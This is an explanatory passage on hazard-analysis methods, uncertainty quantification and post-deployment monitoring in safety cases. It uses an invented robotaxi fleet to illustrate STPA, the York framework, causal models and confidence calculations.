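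The overlap between the two analyses gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Of the 30 hazards, FMEA found 19, the other method found 22, and both found 11. The estimated total is therefore 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, which leaves about eight undiscovered. This estimate is too low if some hazards are obvious to everybody, and too high if each method is suited to different hazards.

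The percentages in the paper imply that five hazards involved interactions between components. The STPA analyst found all five and the FMEA analyst found three. This modestly supports the main claim made for STPA, although the analyst who used STPA also made the initial classification. All five involved interactions inside one car. Neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error, even though the driver can override the automatic braking. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves too little human input for such hazards to appear.

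STPA also gave more detailed causes, including delayed and missing signals. This agrees with earlier comparisons that Sulaman and colleagues review. In one, Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude where radar separation rules would normally prevent it, and found 19 safety requirements missing from the official analysis. In another, Ishimatsu and colleagues found that STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, plus causes the fault trees did not include. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA did most of these earlier comparisons.

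Some of the support for STPA comes from sources other than its developers. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, an older method that starts from what a system is supposed to do. A document on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, cites independent research to support the view that STPA can be more effective than fault trees and FMEA for hazards with systemic causes.

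Engineers are also adapting STPA to autonomous vehicles. *AV-SLAF* combines it with a tree of causes and details of the operating conditions. For autonomous vehicles in a port, the method produced 84 pairs, each linking a vehicle limitation to a condition that could trigger it. This shows that analysts can use the method on such vehicles, but the count can't show how many important pairs are missing.

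Neither Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nor Sulaman and colleagues measured how well analysts agree when they use the same method on the same system. In Stuttgart, only one group worked on each combination of method and system. In the collision-avoidance study, the differences between the lists could have come from the two people as easily as from the two methods. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts probably reach different results from the same information and suggest repeating the comparison with teams of three or four. If two STPA teams disagreed as much as the STPA and FMEA analysts did, hiring a second team might help more than choosing a better method.

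### Scoring a method against events

Both studies scored the methods against hazard lists that the analysts had written, so a hazard missing from every list would not have lowered any method's score. Neither study compared the lists with hazards that later occurred in service, though that comparison would be far more relevant to a safety case.

Leveson and John Thomas report something closer to such a test in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). They write that in some comparisons, analysts did not know about an accident that had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. Concealing the accident removes most of the hindsight bias. However, they developed and promote the method, so a replication by independent researchers would be more convincing.

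Nuclear safety researchers have run this kind of test on another type of analysis. In an international study summarised by the NRC, analysts used several methods to predict how reactor operators would perform in emergencies, and researchers compared the predictions with what real crews did in a simulator. A follow-up at an American plant's simulator, also reported by the NRC, found largely the same strengths and weaknesses in the methods. These methods predict how people will perform in a given scenario, whereas an analyst looking for interaction hazards also has to come up with the scenario.

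Researchers could run a similar test for robotaxis by giving several teams a description of a fleet as it was before a stoppage, without mentioning the stoppage. They would check whether each team found the hazard and how highly the team ranked it. Ranking matters because a team could find almost any hazard by listing thousands of possibilities. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but did not count the irrelevant ones.

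If one method found 60% of concealed hazards and another found 40%, such a test would need nearly 100 independent attempts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fleet stoppages are too rare to supply that many cases, so most would have to come from other industries or from simulations with planted hazards.

### The York framework and its expert support

The Safer Complex Systems framework, from the York study, covers regulation and management as well as technology. Its central idea is that causes of complexity have consequences that can lead to systemic failure, even when no part is faulty. Controls, applied in the design or during operation, reduce the risk of failure. Exacerbating factors increase it by amplifying the consequences or weakening the controls. An analyst considers these at three layers: governance, management, and task and technical. An invented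 analysis of the robotaxi service might look like this.

| Layer | Cause of complexity | Consequence | Exacerbating factor | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Different bodies oversee vehicles, traffic lights and electricity | Nobody is responsible for how a fleet behaves in a power cut | Pressure to approve new services quickly | A permit condition requiring drills for a city-wide outage |
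| Management | 1,000 vehicles share ten assistants | Each vehicle's wait depends on the whole fleet | Good response times persuade managers to cut staff | Reserve staff, and a manager with authority to recall vehicles |
| Task and technical | All vehicles run the same software | They all ask for help at the same time | Nobody knows how often vehicles ask at dark lights | A limit on how many vehicles may wait in the road |

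Burton and colleagues distinguish controls that let a system cope with foreseen events (robustness) from those that let it absorb unforeseen ones (resilience). The reserve staff in the example provide robustness against a power cut. A manager who can recall vehicles for any reason adds some resilience, since a recall could also help in an emergency nobody had predicted.

The framework includes guide-words, such as "multiple jurisdictions" and "inter-connectivity", to prompt a group of experts from different fields. The guide-words are categories of causes, consequences, failures and controls that recurred in past cases, so they can help the experts decide where to look, but they don't cover every way a system can fail. Burton and colleagues intend the framework to supplement existing methods by making analysts reconsider the system boundary and who has a stake in the system. For example,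 an analyst could use it to decide that the electricity company belongs in the analysis, then use STPA to examine how the company communicates with the robotaxi operator.

Support for the framework comes mainly from expert judgement and past cases. McDermid and colleagues held a stakeholder workshop, collected questionnaire responses, received comments on drafts from an advisory group, and considered nearly 30 case studies, from the *Challenger* space shuttle to the Grenfell Tower fire. In September 2020, Engineering X tested the framework in two online workshops with 131 participants from 20 countries. Judith Hackitt, who chaired the programme that commissioned the work, said participants found the framework "broadly helpful" but that it needed much more testing.

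Experts are good judges of whether a vocabulary makes sense in their industry. With people from many countries and fields, the workshops could reveal a category that worked for aircraft but not for hospitals. But participants can find a framework helpful even if it doesn't lead them to hazards they would otherwise have missed. Engineering X would learn more by giving the same system to several teams, some with the guide-words and some without, and comparing the hazards they find.

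Burton and colleagues published two applications. Their analysis of lane-keeping systems is better evidence than their analysis of the Uber crash, because it came before Britain had decided whether to allow the systems. Besides the red X gap, they identified broader concerns, such as drivers trusting the system too much and risk shifting from one group to another. Researchers could now compare those concerns with the problems that lane-keeping systems have had in use, including any that the analysis missed.

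### Causal models of the setting

An analyst can describe interactions more precisely with a causal model than with a table of guide-words. In a structural causal model, an equation or probability rule gives each variable's value from the values of its direct causes. The analyst can then work out the effect of changing one variable while leaving the rules for the others unchanged.

Suppose the operator of the invented fleet schedules five assistants for quiet hours, when 500 requests arrive per hour, and ten for busy hours, when 1,150 do. Waits average about 22 seconds in quiet hours and a minute in busy ones. Because waits are longer when more assistants are working, someone using a program that only finds patterns might conclude that fewer assistants would shorten them. A causal model includes the operator's staffing rule. To predict the effect of a staff cut, the analyst replaces that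 rule with "five assistants" and keeps the rest of the model. In busy hours, 1,150 requests would then arrive per hour for five assistants who can answer only 600, so waits would grow.

The same distinction applies to world models, AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that such a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions. A safety argument also has to establish how worse visibility or less reliable sensors would affect safety.

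*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a model that combines causal links with probabilities and explicit safety constraints. The model represents the conditions in the vehicle and its surroundings under which the vehicle can operate safely. A computer can check the model, and engineers can use it to trace hazards, derive requirements and monitor the vehicle in service. Examples from automated driving show how an engineer would use the model, but a direct comparison with STPA would be needed to find out whether it reveals hazards that STPA misses.

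A reviewer can check what a causal diagram leaves out, because a missing arrow is a claim that one thing does not directly affect another. For example, if a diagram has no arrow from stopped vehicles to new requests, the reviewer can see the omission and object. The same omission would be much easier to overlook in a fault tree.

Scale is a serious problem. Ten variables can be linked by arrows in about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways, even without loops. Loops make the model larger. In the fleet, stopped vehicles lead to requests, which lead to more stopped vehicles, so a standard model needs a separate copy of each variable for every time step. With 20 variables per vehicle, 1,000 vehicles and one step per minute, modeling one hour takes 1.2 million variables. Engineers can simplify the model by using the same equations for every vehicle, or by replacing individual vehicles with totals such as the length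 of the queue. But they have to decide which details are safe to drop, and the backlog depends on a link between vehicles that hardly matters on an ordinary day.

Someone also has to specify the model's arrows, which represent causal links. *CausalOps* (2023), which describes how companies could build and maintain such models, relies on system and safety engineers for this knowledge. The engineers draw much of it from existing hazard analyses, which saves effort, but the model can then have the same gaps as those analyses. Data can reveal some of the missing links, provided that the fleet has already operated in conditions where they have a visible effect.

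## Measuring and stating the uncertainty left in a safety case

Every method of looking for hazards will miss some, so a safety case should also state how much doubt remains. Engineers can quantify some doubts, such as the uncertainty in an average response time estimated from six months of records. The chance that everyone has overlooked an interaction is much harder to quantify.

### Four levels of uncertainty

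In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd use a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples below apply it to the invented robotaxi fleet.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a random process with a known distribution | When the next request will arrive on an ordinary day | Nothing, but the operator can plan for it |
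| 2 | The value of a number, given limited data | The average number of requests an hour | More data of the same kind |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether six months without a large outage are a fair guide to the next year | Data from other conditions |
| 4 | How the system is structured | Whether stopped vehicles cause other vehicles to send requests | Someone with other knowledge of the system |

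At each level, the uncertainty can be mild, severe or total. Engineers who suspect that stopped robotaxis block others, but can only guess how often, have severe uncertainty about the system's structure. Engineers who have never thought of it have total uncertainty, or ignorance. Burton and Herd treat both cases as ontological uncertainty, which concerns "unknown unknowns". Nobody can resolve it by examining the model, because the relevant part is missing from it. Resolving it requires an outside view, such as that of San Francisco's emergency dispatchers, who knew that robotaxis were blocking fire crews when response-time records alone could not have shown it.

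Burton and Herd link emergence to this highest level, level 4, because emergent behaviour has to be described in different terms from the parts. In their example, no single pixel of a camera image contains anything like a pedestrian. But emergent behaviour need not stay at level 4. Engineers now have equations for phantom traffic jams, so most of the remaining doubt is about how particular drivers and cars behave, which they can measure.

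Boundary errors can also be at different levels. The small safety case includes the assumption that requests arrive at about the usual rate. Doubt about that assumption is at level 3, since records from a large outage could settle it. If the analysis leaves out ambulances and nobody has noticed, the error is at level 4.

### What ordinary data cannot settle

A risk estimate from a model holds only if the model has the right structure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that makes this dependence explicit:

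R = P · R(right) + (1 − P) · R(wrong)

Here P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R(right) is the risk if it is, and R(wrong) is the risk if it isn't. Suppose a model of the fleet estimates the chance of a city-wide stoppage at 1 in 10,000 a year. The engineers are 95% confident in the model, and if it is wrong, the chance is 1 in 5 a year. The overall risk is then about 1% a year, a hundred times the model's figure. If better data halved the model's figure, the overall risk would still be about 1%.

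By Bayes's rule, evidence shifts the odds between two models only if one of them makes that evidence more likely. Two models, one in which stopped vehicles block others and one in which they don't, both predict about four stopped vehicles on an ordinary day. Years of ordinary records would therefore hardly change P, although they would make the estimate of the average request rate very precise. R(wrong) is also hard to estimate, because nobody can calculate the risk from an interaction they haven't thought of.

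### How 99.5% can miss a target of 98%

Doubts about whether evidence is relevant are easier to include in a calculation. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, do this with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. After r successes and s failures in testing, they are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

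uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 before any tests and shrinks as results come in. The estimated success rate is belief plus half the uncertainty, which gives whatever is unknown an even chance of success.

An engineer may also doubt the source of the results. In trust discounting, she multiplies belief and disbelief by her degree of trust in the source and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. A discounted opinion is like one based on fewer tests, so its confidence interval is wider.

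*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses such opinions to judge whether a machine-learning function meets its safety requirements. For example, suppose a detector needs a recall of at least 98%, meaning that it must find at least 98% of real objects, and it finds 39,800 out of 40,000, or 99.5%. Suppose also that the engineers have 99.5% trust in the labels that say what each test image contains, and 99% trust that the images represent real roads.

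| Doubts included | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests only | 99.50% | 99.43–99.57% |
| Labels as well | 99.25% | 98.2–99.8% |
| Labels and representativeness | 98.76% | 96.3–99.9% |

The estimate is above the target, but the lower end of the interval is well below it. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence that the detector meets its target should not accept the result, even though the detector missed only one object in 200.

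The result is very sensitive to the trust values. If trust in the images were 99.9% instead of 99%, the lower end would be almost exactly 98%. Few engineers could defend choosing one of these trust values over the other, so the calculation is more useful for showing which doubt matters most than for deciding whether the detector passes.

Herd and Burton's own experiment had a similar result. Their neural network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of about 98%. Allowing for the small number of signs reduced the lower end of the interval for recall to 95.6%, and doubt about the network's confidence scores reduced it to 94%. If the test images covered only 90% of the listed combinations of weather, light and road conditions, the lower end would fall to 70%. Herd and Burton accept that further studies are needed to show how well these intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty.

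A discount can only cover a doubt that someone has already thought of. The list of driving conditions may be incomplete, and the calculation won't show which conditions are missing.

### Calculating confidence in a whole argument

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in entire safety arguments. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques from 15 papers. They reproduced the proposers' examples where they could, then altered them slightly to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the techniques gave implausible results. They could not test the other three this way, because two lacked an example they could reproduce and the third's example did not suit this kind of alteration.

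Six techniques let good evidence for some claims hide bad evidence for another. In one altered example, the evidence about one of a system's 21 hazards was strongly negative, but the score for how well the evidence supported the top-level safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. An engineer who looked only at that score could miss an uncontrolled hazard.

The way analysts counted hazards also affected the results of three techniques. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

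A third flaw concerns ontological uncertainty. One technique took confidence in the completeness of the hazard list as an input. Lowering that input from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the resulting confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%, so the technique gave nearly the same reassurance even to someone who believed the list was almost certainly incomplete.

The techniques had little evidence in their favour. One team compared its formula with the judgements of 31 master's students and found that the two differed by about one step on a five-point scale, roughly as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. But the team had used the same data to tune the formula. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy. Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests, such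 as whether different people get similar results and whether systems with higher confidence scores later have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these problems come from calculating too early. In their method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first examine objections and check that the argument is logically sound. A claim with strongly negative evidence would fail at that stage, so an average could not hide it. The reviewers estimate confidence only after these checks, then multiply it by their confidence that the conditions each step depends on are met, such as the hazard list being complete. In the example above, 90% confidence in the rest of the argument and 0.1% confidence in the list would give 0.09% instead of 86%.

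This answers the criticism of the arithmetic, but people still have to estimate their confidence in the hazard list, and a team that has overlooked an interaction may sincerely put it at 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also stopped recommending two of their earlier formulas for general use. One multiplied the confidence in each claim, and the other added up the doubts. With 20 claims at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives 36% overall confidence, while the doubts add up to 100%, leaving zero confidence. They now choose a formula according to how the claims fit together, for example whether they cover separate problems or address the same one in different ways. They treat numbers as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments or deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed practitioners and found them sceptical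 that a number could capture such judgements.

### Writing the doubts down

A written statement of doubt also has to be specific, because readers can misunderstand vague wording. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

Burton and Herd adopt a method by Hawkins and colleagues that separates the argument for safety from the argument for confidence in it. For each piece of context, evidence or inference, the engineers explain why they believe it, list the remaining doubts, called assurance deficits, and argue that these are too small to matter. In the small safety case for the robotaxi service, the deficits would include the absence of response times from a large outage and, more seriously, the lack of any claim about how the vehicles affect one another.

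Listing a deficit can lead engineers to change the requirement instead of looking for more evidence. Burton and Herd consider a pedestrian detector whose developers cannot fully define what a pedestrian looks like. One remedy Burton and Herd propose is to require the system to detect all obstacles. A robotaxi operator who cannot predict the request rate in an emergency could similarly limit how many vehicles may wait in the road, whatever the cause.

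In Assurance 2.0, a safety case includes defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. For the claim that an assistant responds within a minute, one defeater would be that a city-wide power cut could produce requests faster than staff can answer them. The operator could defeat it with a drill in which hundreds of vehicles send requests at once. Otherwise, the operator must change the design or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

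Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. That standard is hard to meet for a fleet in a city that keeps changing, and it is hard for a team to know when they have met it, because they may have missed the most important defeater.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, doubts the whole safety case approach. Her criticisms in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) are still debated. One is that safety cases can encourage confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe may look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

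*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares her criticisms with those of Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case missed the main dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He wanted safety cases to be about managing risk instead of assuming safety.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that research has shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

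Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". A comparison between industries would be weak evidence, since regulators may require safety cases in an industry because it is dangerous.

Defeaters are a sensible response to confirmation bias, but the people who wrote the argument may choose objections they can easily answer. One technique that Graydon and Holloway examined was also meant to reduce this bias, by having reviewers rate the weakness of each piece of evidence as well as its strength, but it was the one that obscured a badly controlled hazard among 21. An operator would probably do better to pay a separate team that includes people from outside the company, such as ambulance dispatchers, and that team could use STPA to find defeaters.

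### Assurance after deployment

A safety case can also become invalid after approval, when the fleet grows or the city changes. Burton and Herd therefore describe assurance as a loop that continues in service. If experience supports an assumption, the operator can repeat the analysis and perhaps relax a restriction. If experience contradicts an assumption, the operator may have to restrict the service or withdraw it until there is a convincing new argument.

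Staged expansion follows this pattern, but success at one stage may be a poor guide to the next. In the invented fleet with ten assistants, 1,000 vehicles can each send up to 1.2 requests an hour before the queue grows indefinitely, even if no vehicle blocks another. Doubling the fleet without adding assistants cuts that limit to 0.6. Vehicles that each sent 0.7 requests an hour would have an excellent record at the first stage but overwhelm the assistants at the second, even though their behavior had not changed. Permission to expand should therefore depend on the spare capacity of shared services as well as on past safety.

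Burton and McDermid propose that operators and manufacturers agree on a set of risk indicators when a system enters service, with a baseline and an acceptable range for each. Operators would report some of the indicators to regulators and adjust the targets as use grows. Burton and McDermid also describe a British proposal for a separate regulator to monitor vehicles in use. The regulator would work with any manufacturer whose vehicles had too many accidents, and might revise the technical rules if every make had the same problem.

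An accident rate is too slow an indicator for a fleet. Burton and McDermid mention a target of one hazardous event per ten million hours, but 1,000 vehicles running day and night would need more than a year to accumulate that many hours. For the invented fleet, the length of the queue for assistance is a good leading indicator, meaning one that changes before harm occurs.

In 2025 and 2026, operators and regulators used parts of this approach for whole fleets. Waymo has an alert for sudden rises in requests, and BMW can switch its system off where emergency stops cluster. Both measures pair an indicator with a possible response, but neither is a public commitment to suspend service when the indicator reaches a stated level.

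The global rules of June 2026 also require monitoring after deployment, and California's 30-second limit for the emergency phone line sets a clear threshold for one shared service. China responded more strongly by suspending new permits, but it did so after the failure in Wuhan, not because an indicator had crossed an agreed limit. These examples suggest that fleet monitoring is becoming normal, but agreeing in advance on what would stop a fleet is still rare.

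### One assumption as a monitored claim

The small safety case assumes that stopped vehicles are rare enough for traffic to flow around them. This is a boundary assumption because the operator does not control that traffic. For the version of the fleet with ten assistants, the operator could turn the assumption into a claim and check it continuously. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Content |
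|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 50 of the 1,000 vehicles are obstructing traffic at any time |
| Indicator | The number of vehicles that have stood in a traffic lane for over a minute, other than at a working red light, updated every ten seconds |
| Threshold | 50 vehicles across the city, or ten in one district |
| Immediate action | Vehicles accept no new passengers, and those still moving park out of the traffic at the first safe place; the operator alerts emergency dispatchers |
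| Condition for resuming | Engineers have explained the event and revised the safety case |

The indicator counts stopped vehicles whatever the reason, so it would respond to flat batteries or a failed software update as well as to a shortage of assistants. This gives some protection against causes nobody has thought of. An ordinary traffic jam could also trigger it, so the operator would lose some fares to false alarms.

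The action has to be automatic. In the model where stopped vehicles block others, the count reaches 50 about two minutes into a city-wide power cut. About three minutes later, more than 310 vehicles have stopped, and the jam can then outlast the power cut. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. Vehicles would also need to follow the parking rule without instructions if they lost contact with the operator, as the cars in Wuhan may have done.

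The threshold still depends on the model. If each stopped vehicle caused twice as many extra requests as the model assumes, the jam could sustain itself with only about 105 vehicles stopped. By the time the indicator reached 50, about 140 would already be stopped, because the indicator excludes vehicles that have been stopped for less than a minute. The operator would need a drill to find out whether the model underestimates the extra requests.
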